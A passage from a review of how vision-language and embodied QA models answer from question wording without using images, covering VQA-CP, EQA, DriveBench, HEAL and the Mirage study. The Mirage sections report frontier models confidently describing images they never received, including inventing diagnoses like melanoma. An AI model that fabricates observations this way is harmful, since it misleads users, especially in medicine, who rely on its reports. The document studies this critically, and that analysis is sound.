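for the most influential object. The weight w(a) is small when the two answers are similar in meaning, as with "cow" and "cattle". SCR reached 49.5% when people's written explanations identified the relevant objects, and 48.5% when the method simply took them from the nouns in the question and answer. The second figure was an early sign that the human guidance might matter less than it seemed.

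### Where the points came from

The table gives scores in per cent, mostly from the comparison by Chen and colleagues. The learned-mixin rows are from a 2020 re-examination by Damien Teney and others, and the RUBi rows are from the original RUBi paper, which used its own base network.

| Method | Base network | VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SAN | 24.96 | 38.35 | 11.14 | 21.74 | 52.02 |
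| GVQA | SAN | 31.30 | 57.99 | 13.68 | 22.14 | 48.24 |
| None | RUBi's own | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 | 63.10 |
| RUBi | RUBi's own | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 | 61.16 |
| None | UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| Adversarial, both terms | UpDn | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 | 62.75 |
| Learned-mixin | UpDn | 48.78 | 72.78 | 14.61 | 45.58 | 63.26 |
| Learned-mixin +H | UpDn | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | 56.35 |
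| Learned-mixin +H, with CSS | UpDn | 58.95 | 84.37 | 49.42 | 48.21 | 59.91 |
| HINT | UpDn | 47.70 | 70.04 | 10.68 | 46.31 | 62.35 |
| SCR | UpDn | 49.45 | 72.36 | 10.93 | 48.02 | 62.20 |

The middle columns are breakdowns of the VQA-CP v2 score. Reruns do not always give the same scores. Chen and colleagues got 61.64% on VQA v2 for learned-mixin +H, about five points more than the table shows, and only 50.56% for RUBi on UpDn. Small differences in the last column therefore mean little.

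Scores in the "Other" column hardly change. RUBi gained nearly nine points overall but none on these questions. Judging from the scores, yes/no questions make up about 29% of the test, number questions 15% and the rest 56%. On that basis, yes/no questions account for all of HINT's gain and about nine-tenths of SCR's. These are the questions where a model that follows the training prior scores below chance, so it can gain several points just by abandoning the prior and many more by reversing it.

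### Guessing the opposite

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) tested how well a program could do just by reversing the answer frequencies in the training data. Their program uses only the question's opening words and ignores the image. It counts how often each answer follows those words in training, then picks an answer at random, with probability inversely proportional to its count. If training has 80 "yes" and 20 "no", the program picks "no" 80% of the time.

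This program scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions in VQA-CP v2, higher than any published method it was compared with. CSS, which was not in that comparison, scored slightly higher, with 84.37% and 49.42%. We can't tell from these two scores whether a model trained with CSS is guessing or doing something better. The program scored 0.02% on "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work.

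Teney and colleagues note that a classifier can identify a question's category (yes/no, number or other) more than 99% of the time. One could therefore send yes/no and number questions to the random program and the rest to an UpDn model with no debiasing. By the proportions above, this combination would score about 57%, and only CSS scores higher among the methods in the table.

None of the published methods reverses the answers so openly, but a reasonable-looking training rule can have the same result. Teney and colleagues deliberately built one as a simple baseline. It pairs each question with a random photograph and lowers the probability of the original answer, on the grounds that nothing in the new photograph supports it. In the example of the 100 plates, the average probability of the original answer is 0.8 if the model always says "white" when the photograph is irrelevant, 0.5 if it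 is undecided, and 0.2 if it always says "black". The rule therefore favours a model that answers "black" when it has no evidence, although such a model should either follow the prior or have no preference. CSS may have a similar effect when it labels a picture without the tie "not green".

With a strong weight on this rule, the score on VQA-CP v2 rose from 38.82% to 55.37%. Teney and colleagues also tested the same model on 8,000 questions held back from the training set, where its score fell from 64.73% to 54.24%. The drop came mostly from the model answering against the prior in the training data.

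Most earlier papers could not have detected such a loss, because they checked ordinary performance by training a second copy of the model on VQA v2. In VQA v2, "yes" and "no" are closer to balanced for each type of question, so there is little to reverse. The retrained copy of the random-photograph model lost less than three points. All the scores in the last column of the table have this weakness. They show that a method does little harm when trained on balanced data, but they do not measure the model that earned the VQA-CP score.

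Teney and colleagues' remaining objection is that many researchers tuned their methods on the VQA-CP test set, because the dataset has no validation set, the separate data normally used for tuning. An out-of-distribution test is supposed to represent conditions unknown in advance. Researchers who try several settings and keep the one that scores best on the test will tend to select settings that reverse the prior, even without intending to.

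Some researchers had been open about this. Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued that a proper validation set would need answer frequencies unlike those of both the training and the test set, which makes little sense when the only answers are "yes" and "no". They chose starting values by a general rule and searched only near them. Clark and colleagues stated that they had tuned the penalty in learned-mixin +H on the test set and called this an important caveat. Their plain learned-mixin has no such setting, so that objection does not apply to its nine-point gain. The gain is still open to another objection, because the method's question-only model takes the question's type as input, and Agrawal and colleagues had used that same label to divide the data.

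The evidence for the method is stronger outside VQA. Clark and colleagues also tried it on text-only tasks, including a reading test with added distractor sentences. The bias product raised the score on that test from 42.54 to 47.17 without any tuning on it. However, they still designed the biased model knowing which bias the test targeted, and their paper's title refers to "known" biases. Assuming the bias is known is reasonable in some applications, but it is a problem when a high score is meant to show that a model has learned to use images in general.

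The practice did not stop immediately after this warning. *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2020) also pairs questions with random photographs and minimises P(original answer | question, random photograph). This rule has essentially the same form as the baseline that Teney and colleagues had built to be of no practical use. Zhu and colleagues describe their method as balancing the data and report 57.59% on VQA-CP v2.

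### Irrelevant regions worked just as well

HINT and SCR seem less exposed to this criticism because they teach the model where the evidence is. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether that teaching caused the gains. All three also worked on the paper with Teney, so the two critiques are not fully independent. They trained HINT and SCR normally, then with misleading guidance. One version inverted the human records, directing the model to the regions people had found *least* useful. Two others gave every region a random importance, either fixed or redrawn on each pass through the data.

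| Guidance | HINT, VQA-CP v2 | SCR, VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The guidance made no measurable difference to scores averaged over five runs. The versions also got the same questions right and wrong about nine times out of ten. This is a much stronger result than a failure to reproduce the original scores, because the gain of eight or nine points was real but did not depend on which parts of the image the model had learned to focus on.

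Shrestha and colleagues propose that both methods work by disturbing what the model has memorised. Accuracy on the training questions fell by 6 to 14 points, and accuracy on ordinary VQA v2 fell too. To test the idea, they replaced the guidance with a term that has nothing to do with images. It trains the network to give every possible answer a score of zero, alongside the usual training:

L = L(scores, correct answers) + L(scores, all zeros)

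Applying the extra term to a fixed 1% of the data raised UpDn to 48.9%. The result supports their account but leaves the mechanism unclear. If the term applied to every example and training minimized the loss exactly, all scores would be halved and the highest-scoring answer would stay the same. The benefit must then come from something that happens before training reaches that minimum. For example, the frequent answers may lose their lead in score before the rest of the network has adjusted.

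Teney and colleagues raise another possible cause. The questions with human records happen to have answer frequencies closer to those of the test set, so training on them could leak information about the test set. That would also explain why random guidance did as well as real guidance, since all versions used the same questions. It would not explain why the all-zeros term worked, because that term needs no human records.

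A language prior helps on data that follow it, so a model that stops using the prior may answer fewer training questions correctly even if it uses the image well. Shrestha and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that a model with real visual grounding would improve on both the training and test sets. Their results with random regions are convincing, but the fall in training accuracy adds little to their case.

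Real guidance had some effect on which image regions the models relied on. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often a correct answer depended most on one of the three regions that people had found most relevant. With real guidance, this was true of 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, which is low but higher than with irrelevant or random guidance. Cadene and colleagues had earlier found that adding RUBi to UpDn left the agreement between the model's attention and people's practically unchanged at 0.45, compared with 0.62 between people. Accuracy on VQA-CP and dependence on the relevant region can evidently change separately.

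Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend the general approach. They point out that these methods assume the relevant object is present in the model's input features, but the object detector has often missed or mislabelled it. Guiding the model towards a region is of little use if the region's features do not contain the answer. When they corrected the evaluation conditions for this, the methods became much more effective. This result is a good reason not to write off visual guidance, which Shrestha and colleagues also considered worth pursuing. But it concerns what the methods could achieve with better features, and gives no reason to credit the original gains to grounding, since random regions had produced the same gains with the same features.

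### What was left on the harder questions

Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods on "other" questions alone, and also testing the same trained model on held-out questions that follow the training frequencies. Some improvement remains under these conditions. Their random-photograph rule, at a moderate weight, raised accuracy on the "other" questions of VQA-CP v2 from 45.96% to 47.95%, but lowered it by about two points on the held-out questions that follow the training frequencies. A method called unshuffling gained 4.7 points on the first set and lost 0.8 on the second. Gradient supervision, which learns from matched counterfactual examples, gained about 1.4 points on both. This last result is the most encouraging, because a model that has merely exchanged one prior for another cannot improve on both sets. Teney and collaborators developed all three methods and tuned them on "other"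 questions, and RUBi or learned-mixin might also look better if tuned the same way.

Gains of one to five points are small for methods that had seemed to add ten or twenty. They also concern only one shortcut, the link between a question's opening words and its answer. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2021) built a test, GQA-OOD, on which a model cannot benefit from reversing its prior as it can on VQA-CP. GQA-OOD leaves the training data unchanged and scores rare and common answers separately within the same kinds of question. A model that reverses its prior gains on the rare answers but visibly loses on the common ones. All seven models and three debiasing methods they tested did poorly on the rare answers.

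Dancette and colleagues found that existing debiasing methods were largely ineffective on VQA-CE, the collection of counterexamples they assembled from their word-and-object rules. The design of the question-only branch may explain this, because the branch can discount an answer only if the words alone predict it. It never receives the image, so it cannot discount "tennis" when the shortcut depends on seeing a racket.

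## Embodied Question Answering: agents that never see the environment

Visual question answering models receive one fixed photograph. In embodied question answering, an *agent*, a program that controls a simulated body, has to move until its camera shows what the question is about. An agent that starts in a bedroom can still guess the colour of a car in the garage from the words of the question, without moving, even though the task seems to require seeing the car.

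Das, Datta and colleagues (2017), in *Embodied Question Answering*, proposed the task, which they presented at a conference in 2018. One attempt at a question goes as follows:

1. The agent starts somewhere in a simulated house that was not part of its training. It receives a question such as "What color is the car?" but no map.
2. At each step it gets one camera image and chooses to move forward, turn left, turn right or stop.
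3. After it stops, an answering network combines the question with the last five images and picks an answer from a fixed list.

The agent first learns by imitating the shortest path to the object, then by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct answer and small rewards for getting closer. At test time it starts 10, 30 or 50 actions from the object (roughly 1, 5 or 11 metres).

A program generated the questions from each house's labels. The questions were about which room an object is in, what colour it is, or what is on, above, below or next to it. Das and colleagues tried to avoid the language priors found in earlier datasets. They dropped any question whose answers had a normalised entropy below 0.5, where 0 means that the answer is always the same and 1 means that all answers are equally common. For example, they discarded "What room is the refrigerator located in?" because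 the answer is nearly always the kitchen.

### A question-only classifier against the agents

In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) trained a simple model on the questions and answers alone. It averages the vectors that represent the question's words and feeds the result to a linear classifier. The model never enters the house, so its score is the same at every starting distance. In the table, PACMAN is the agent by Das and colleagues, and NMC is a later agent from the same group. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

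| Program | 10 actions away | 30 actions away | 50 actions away |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACMAN | 50.21 | 42.26 | 40.76 |
| NMC | 53.58 | 46.21 | 44.32 |
| Question only, look-up of training answers | 48.45 | 48.45 | 48.45 |
| Question only, linear classifier | 50.34 | 50.34 | 50.34 |

The classifier beat both agents when they started from the two longer distances. When they started 10 actions away, where the object is often already in view, it matched PACMAN and scored three points below NMC.

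The dataset allowed this for two reasons. First, although the test houses were new, 927 of the 933 test questions also occurred in training, so a program could look up the most common training answer to almost every one. Second, the filter removed questions with nearly certain answers but left many with a strong favourite. For example, a question with two possible answers, one of which is right in 88% of houses, has a normalised entropy of about 0.53 and stays in the dataset.

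The agents did worse even though they had the same questions to learn from. A likely cause is that the answering network was trained on images from the shortest path, which ends at the object, but was tested on whatever the agent's camera showed when it stopped. When Anand and colleagues gave the network images from the shortest path, it scored 55.9%. PACMAN's accuracy also fell by more than nine points as the starting distance grew, so the images did affect its answers, though often for the worse.

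### Removing one input at a time

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, extended the test to other inputs. They replaced the images, the language or both with zeros and left the rest of each model unchanged. For question answering, they supplied ideal information about the scene, so that poor navigation could not affect the result. Besides EQA, the dataset by Das and colleagues, they used IQUAD V1, which asks about objects in simulated kitchens. These are the scores in unfamiliar scenes, in per cent:

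| Input | EQA | IQUAD V1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 19.8 | 41.7 |
| Vision only | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| Language only | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| Both | 64.0 | 88.3 |

The difference comes from how the scenes were made. People furnished the EQA houses, and their habits made some answers much more common than others. About half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" are "grey". IQUAD V1 uses randomly generated arrangements of objects, so the answer to "Is there a mug?" is "yes" about as often as "no". Two of its three question types have two equally common answers, and the third asks for a count from 0 to 3. Guessing therefore gets 50%, 50% and 25%, an average of 41.7%, and knowing the question's wording doesn't improve on that.

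Goyal and colleagues attempted the same balancing with second photographs, but a simulator can supply the missing scene every time. It also leaves no prior to reverse, so guessing the opposite, which worked on VQA-CP, would gain nothing. However, the random scenes are less realistic. A household robot would benefit from knowing where people usually keep mugs, and it cannot learn that from random kitchens. The full model also received a map of the true object positions instead of camera images, so the 88.3% does not measure how well it can see.

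How much images improve accuracy on EQA remains uncertain. Thomason and colleagues found a gain of 15 points over language alone, while Anand and colleagues' shortest-path result is less than 6 points above their classifier. In *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception*, Wijmans, Datta and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the task in scans of real homes. Their best model with images scored 46.2% and their best question-only model 38.3%, a difference of only about ten of the 130 validation questions.

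In Room-to-Room, a task in which an agent follows written directions through scanned homes, the language-only agent even outperformed the full agent when both were trained on the correct path regardless of the actions they chose. It reached the goal in unfamiliar homes 22.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the full agent. When Thomason and colleagues instead let the agents follow their own choices during training, the full agent succeeded 21.8% of the time and the language-only agent 13.9%.

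An agent that received only its own past actions and which moves were possible, without images or directions, still reached the goal 17.1% of the time under the original training. That is slightly better than the published baseline, which picks a random direction and walks. On EQA, starting 10 actions away, the action-only agent ended 0.89 metres from the object, closer than the full agent at 0.97 metres. Such an agent can learn priors over movements, such as that a left turn rarely follows a right turn, or how many steps a typical route takes. Balancing the answers to questions would not remove these priors.

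Wijmans and colleagues traced part of the problem to the starting position. The test procedure puts the agent at a random spot, then walks it along the shortest path until the chosen number of actions remains. By then the agent usually faces the right way, so one that only moves forward does well, and a wall stops it from going too far.

### Scoring the route as well as the answer

*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019) responds to the blindfold result by arguing that researchers should measure how much closer the agent gets to the object, as well as its answer accuracy. On that measure, the paper gives the blindfold baseline −0.44 metres when it starts 50 actions away, meaning it gets no closer. The paper's own simple agent got 2.36 metres closer and answered 47.29% of the questions correctly.

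They also tried an easier setting, in which the agent first practises in the new house on questions about a few marker objects. It then got 3.39 metres closer to the object and scored 48.83%, still below the classifier's 50.34%. The agent started 11 metres away, so on average it was still a long way from the object.

An agent's final distance from the object shows whether it moved towards the object, but is much weaker evidence of where its answer came from, since an agent could walk up to a bathtub and still answer "grey" from the question alone. Wijmans and colleagues found that adding vision often made the final distance worse, while it generally improved how well the camera framed the object and reduced collisions. Framing therefore seems the better measure. Repainting the bathtub and asking again, which is easy in a simulator, would test more directly whether the answer depends on what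 the agent sees.

### No-vision controls in 2026

Some newer benchmarks report a blind score from the start. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) built Causal-Plan-Bench, a set of 1,200 questions about physical tasks in first-person videos, such as what must be true before an action can start. As a control, they tested models without the videos, still frames or any text derived from them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 36.99 to 20.07 out of 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 38.18 to 19.42. On the half of the tasks with four answer choices, models without the visual input scored between 22% and 26%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

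Lu and colleagues attribute the low scores of leading models partly to superficial habits of language, but their control does not establish this. On the four-choice tasks, the wording gave no advantage, yet GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 38% with the video, so it was using some information from the video. Its remaining errors could come from guessing plausible answers or from misreading the video. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the candidate questions and graded the open-ended answers, which makes its own score harder to compare with the others.

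*SAW-BENCH* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about the wearer's position and movements in 786 videos recorded with smart glasses. GPT-5.2 scored 31.34% without the video, only slightly above the 29.55% for always choosing the most common answer. With the video it scored 41.04%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 53.89%, and people scored 91.55%.

GPT-5.2's ten-point gain was very uneven. Its score rose from 38% to 63% on questions about changes in a scene. On questions about where the wearer ended up relative to the start, which make up two-fifths of the test, it scored 25.78% with the video, no better than chance. Other models' errors show that failures here need not come from relying on language. When the wearer walked straight ahead while looking left and right, Gemini 3 Flash described the route as a zigzag 60% of the time. It used the video but mistook head turns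 for changes in walking direction.

### Driving questions with black images

On DriveBench, a set of driving questions, several models scored far above chance without usable images. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, took questions about road scenes from an existing dataset and replaced the camera images with black ones. These are the scores on three-choice questions about what a road user is doing, where guessing gets about 33%:

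| Model | Camera image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

People with the images scored 93.3%. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarizes DriveBench as showing that models depend considerably on language priors when the images are degraded. This fits the first four models much better than the last three. The two sizes of Qwen2-VL scored almost the same with images but 33 points apart without them. The larger model may have relied more on the images, or it may have declined to answer when given a black one.

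"Going straight" was the answer to 78.6% of the source dataset's questions about what the car itself would do next. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers, but the wording of the questions still contained clues. Each question identifies an object by the camera that recorded it and its position in the image, and a model can guess from these how a vehicle there is likely to be moving. When Qwen2-VL 7B answered without images, its guesses varied with those positions.

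The way they selected questions may have added to the problem. They favoured questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, reasoning that the image must then contain enough evidence. But GPT-4o can often answer correctly even when the images are black, so this rule could have kept questions that are easy to guess.

When Xie and colleagues asked directly what was wrong with an image, LLaVA-1.5 13B identified weather effects 62% of the time and motion blur 80% of the time. Yet on the driving questions it kept answering "going ahead" whatever the damage. When the question mentioned the damage, several other models answered differently and sometimes said they could not tell. This lowered their accuracy, although saying so is the better answer for a car with a failed camera.

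### Planners and objects that are not there

An agent may also be given an instruction that its surroundings make impossible. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on turning household instructions into formal goals for a robot. In the main experiments, the models received a text list of the objects in the scene and their possible states instead of images, so they could not fail by misreading a picture.

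In the hardest condition, Chakraborty and colleagues swapped the whole object list for one from an unrelated scene. For example, the instruction might be to put soap into the washing machine when the list contains only a table and a plate, so the right output is an empty goal. In VirtualHome, one of two simulated environments, 36.8% of the objects GPT-4o named in this condition were missing from the scene, compared with 1.0% under normal conditions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure was 36.0% when it reasoned before answering and 18.4% when it did not. But reasoning lowered the rate from 2.1% to 0.6% when the instruction merely mentioned an irrelevant object.

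"Hallucination", the word Chakraborty and colleagues use for these errors, may be too strong. A model that translates "put soap into the washing machine" into a goal with a washing machine has followed the instruction faithfully, and may have interpreted its task as translation only, without checking the list. The result is equally bad for a robot. Plans that avoided missing objects were not always sensible either, as when one model was asked to turn on a washing machine that was not there and turned on the shower.

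A smaller experiment compared images with text. Researchers gave three vision-language models instructions that mentioned an absent object and counted how often that object appeared in the goal. For Gemma 3, it appeared 36.67% of the time with an image of the scene, 32.99% with the text list and 24.14% with both. The order was the same for the other two models. Better vision alone would therefore remove only a few points of this error, because most of it remains when the models receive the scene as an exact list.

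Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *VAGUEBENCH*, kept the scene fixed and changed the instructions instead. They shortened instructions such as "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread", and people checked that the task was still clear. Across six agents in simulated homes, the success rate fell by about a fifth and empty plans became about 50% more common, even though objects dropped from the instructions, such as the microwave, were still in the room.

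## The Mirage study: frontier models tested without their images

On DriveBench, several models answered driving questions about as well with black images as with real ones. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested some of the strongest models of late 2025 with no images at all, and didn't tell the models that the images were missing. The models often described the missing images in detail and still answered many benchmark questions correctly.

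### Describing pictures that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues define the *mirage effect* as a response that describes nonexistent visual input without any sign of doubt. They distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, such as adding a wrong detail to an image the model did receive.

To measure it they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from X-rays to licence plates. Each question presupposes a picture, as in "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", but the message contains only text. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is

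mirage rate = 100% − percentage of responses that mention a missing image or express uncertainty

Every model tested averaged more than 60%. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan*, a set of teaching notes on the paper, lists 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. The models clearly invented the details. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a crowd photograph that did not exist.

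Most models reached rates of 90% to 100% once Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation instruction to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data". The models detected the missing images more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces, but adding a line that said the message had one attachment raised the chat rates to similar levels. Because that line is false, a mistake based on it is more understandable than one made in response to a bare question. Software could still create the same situation by accident if an image fails to upload after the rest of the message is ready.

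Asadi and colleagues included the attachment line in their prompts and asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image that were not provided, 200 times each. The model diagnosed diseases more often than it answered "normal" and "no diagnosis" combined. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

The mirage rate is a slightly loose measure, because the judge checked only whether an answer mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. A one-word answer such as "Spanish" would count as a mirage even though it describes nothing.

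### How much accuracy remained

For the second experiment, Asadi and colleagues put questions from six benchmarks to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without the images. Three benchmarks are medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medicine). MMMU-Pro covers university subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME use videos. The *mirage score* is

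mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images, or 47.9%. With images it scored 76.0%, so its mirage score is 47.9 ÷ 76.0, or 63%. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy without images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top.

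These ratios give credit for lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and 55% without has a mirage score of 79%, although 55% is barely better than tossing a coin. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance score c from both figures:

corrected ratio = (accuracy without images − c) ÷ (accuracy with images − c)

In the yes/no example, the ratio falls to 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro's questions as having four options, so GPT-5.1's 63% would become 22.9 ÷ 51.0, or about 45%. The correction can also change how benchmarks compare. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, a small model had almost the same raw ratio on BLINK (0.83) and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse (0.85), but the corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66.

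Asadi and colleagues also state that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. At least two of their own results are exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. On MicroVQA it scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points.

The prompts may also have raised the blind scores. They named the dataset, and when Asadi and colleagues tested the effect of this separately on two benchmarks, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on both. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had learned the datasets' patterns, and some leaked test questions, from the web. The multiple-choice prompts also required the model to select an answer, so it couldn't ask for the picture without breaking the instructions.

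Extended thinking, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before answering, raised accuracy both with and without images. This shows that reasoning helps a model get more out of the text, but not whether it makes the model rely more or less on the image. Better elimination of implausible options could raise both scores without changing how the model uses the image. The comparison was also uneven. GPT-5 used high reasoning effort with images but medium effort without them, because high effort sometimes led to endless loops, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran on default settings because the platform offered no control over its reasoning.

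### Silent removal and open guessing

To find questions that need no image, benchmark builders often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. The only difference was an added instruction telling the model that the image had been removed and asking it to guess and give reasons.

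Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when models were told to guess instead of having the images silently removed. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, 23 had higher scores with silent removal, five had higher scores with open guessing, and two were tied. If a model can answer 45 of 100 questions when the image is silently removed but only 35 when told to guess, a filter based on guessing leaves in at least ten questions that the model can answer without the image. Its correct answers to those questions are then counted as evidence of visual ability.

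Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two regimes, and that when it behaves as though it had an image, it can use cues that it does not use when guessing. That is possible, but they tested one model with one wording. The added sentence contradicts the earlier instruction to answer from the image, and it may instead have led the model to put in less effort or to prefer cautious options. Under any of these explanations, a filter should use the same prompt as the final test, with only the image removed.

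### The text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with three billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 of the public training questions with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that referred to findings in X-rays it had never received, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

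The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers in pretraining. But unlike the radiologists, it had been trained on 100,000 questions written in the same way as the test. For the same reason, a network outscored people on DAQUAR in 2015 when neither had the photographs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, takes the result to mean that "something is deeply wrong". The benchmark is certainly flawed, but results from a model that cannot take images are no evidence about whether Gemini or GPT-5.1 uses an X-ray when it has one.

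### Filtering the questions with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose to repair existing benchmarks with a procedure they call B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the training set and the removed questions, and remove whatever it can answer as well.
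4. Test all the models with images on the questions that remain.

They applied it to three models and three benchmarks without the optional step. About a quarter of each benchmark survived. Scores are in per cent:

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |
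| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |

Removing a question because one model got it right once is a crude rule. MicroVQA questions have five options, so three models guessing independently would remove about half of them even if the wording held no clue. The rule also tends to keep questions whose official answer is wrong or whose wording points to the wrong option, because models are unlikely to pick the answer marked correct. Either could explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from random choice.

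The questions that remain after B-Clean depend on which models were tested. Adding a model requires another blind run, which shrinks the set and makes the older scores incomparable with the new ones. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this and present B-Clean only as a relative comparison, but even that comparison is fragile. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, but the new gaps are about five questions on one benchmark and ten on the other.

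MMMU-Pro shows how filters become less effective over time. Its creators had already removed questions that text-only models could solve, but GPT-5.1 still answered nearly half of the rest correctly without the images. MMStar, another filtered benchmark, has held up better. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) re-examined it with a new pool of models and found that they were exactly as accurate without the image as with it on 20.2% of the questions, compared with the 17.0% expected by chance.

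### From a blind score to an ignored image

Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that models sometimes use images, and the last column of the table supports this. All three models failed every one of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions without the image, but answered between 67% and 73% of them correctly with it. On that benchmark the models clearly use images when they have them, despite mirage scores of 55% to 73%.

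A more direct test changes the image and leaves the question alone. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with yes/no questions such as whether an X-ray shows a particular finding. They replaced the X-ray with another patient's, which either agreed with the original about the finding or had the opposite status. A model that uses the relevant evidence should change its answer far more often in the opposite case. The agreeing X-ray is the control, since a model might change its answer merely because the picture is different. The figures are percentages of the answers that each system originally got right:

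| System | Kept with no X-ray | Changed, agreeing X-ray | Changed, opposite X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Declined to answer | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 42.4 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.3 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.0 | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier (images only) | Not applicable | 17.7 | 59.5 |

Qwen3-VL-32B kept nearly two-thirds of its correct answers without an X-ray, yet its answers followed the finding when it had one. Mistral's did not, since swapping the X-ray changed its answers about equally often whether or not the finding changed. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. A model that does well without images may therefore still use them when it has them, and only swapping the images could show whether it does.

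Even the models that used the X-rays kept about half of their correct answers when the finding was reversed. Much of this must come from failure to recognise the finding rather than from language priors, because the RAD-DINO classifier, which receives no text, kept 40%.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) show that the opposite inference also fails. They tested seven open models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Without the image, accuracy fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, close to chance. Judged by the mirage score, corrected for chance, these models depend almost entirely on the picture.

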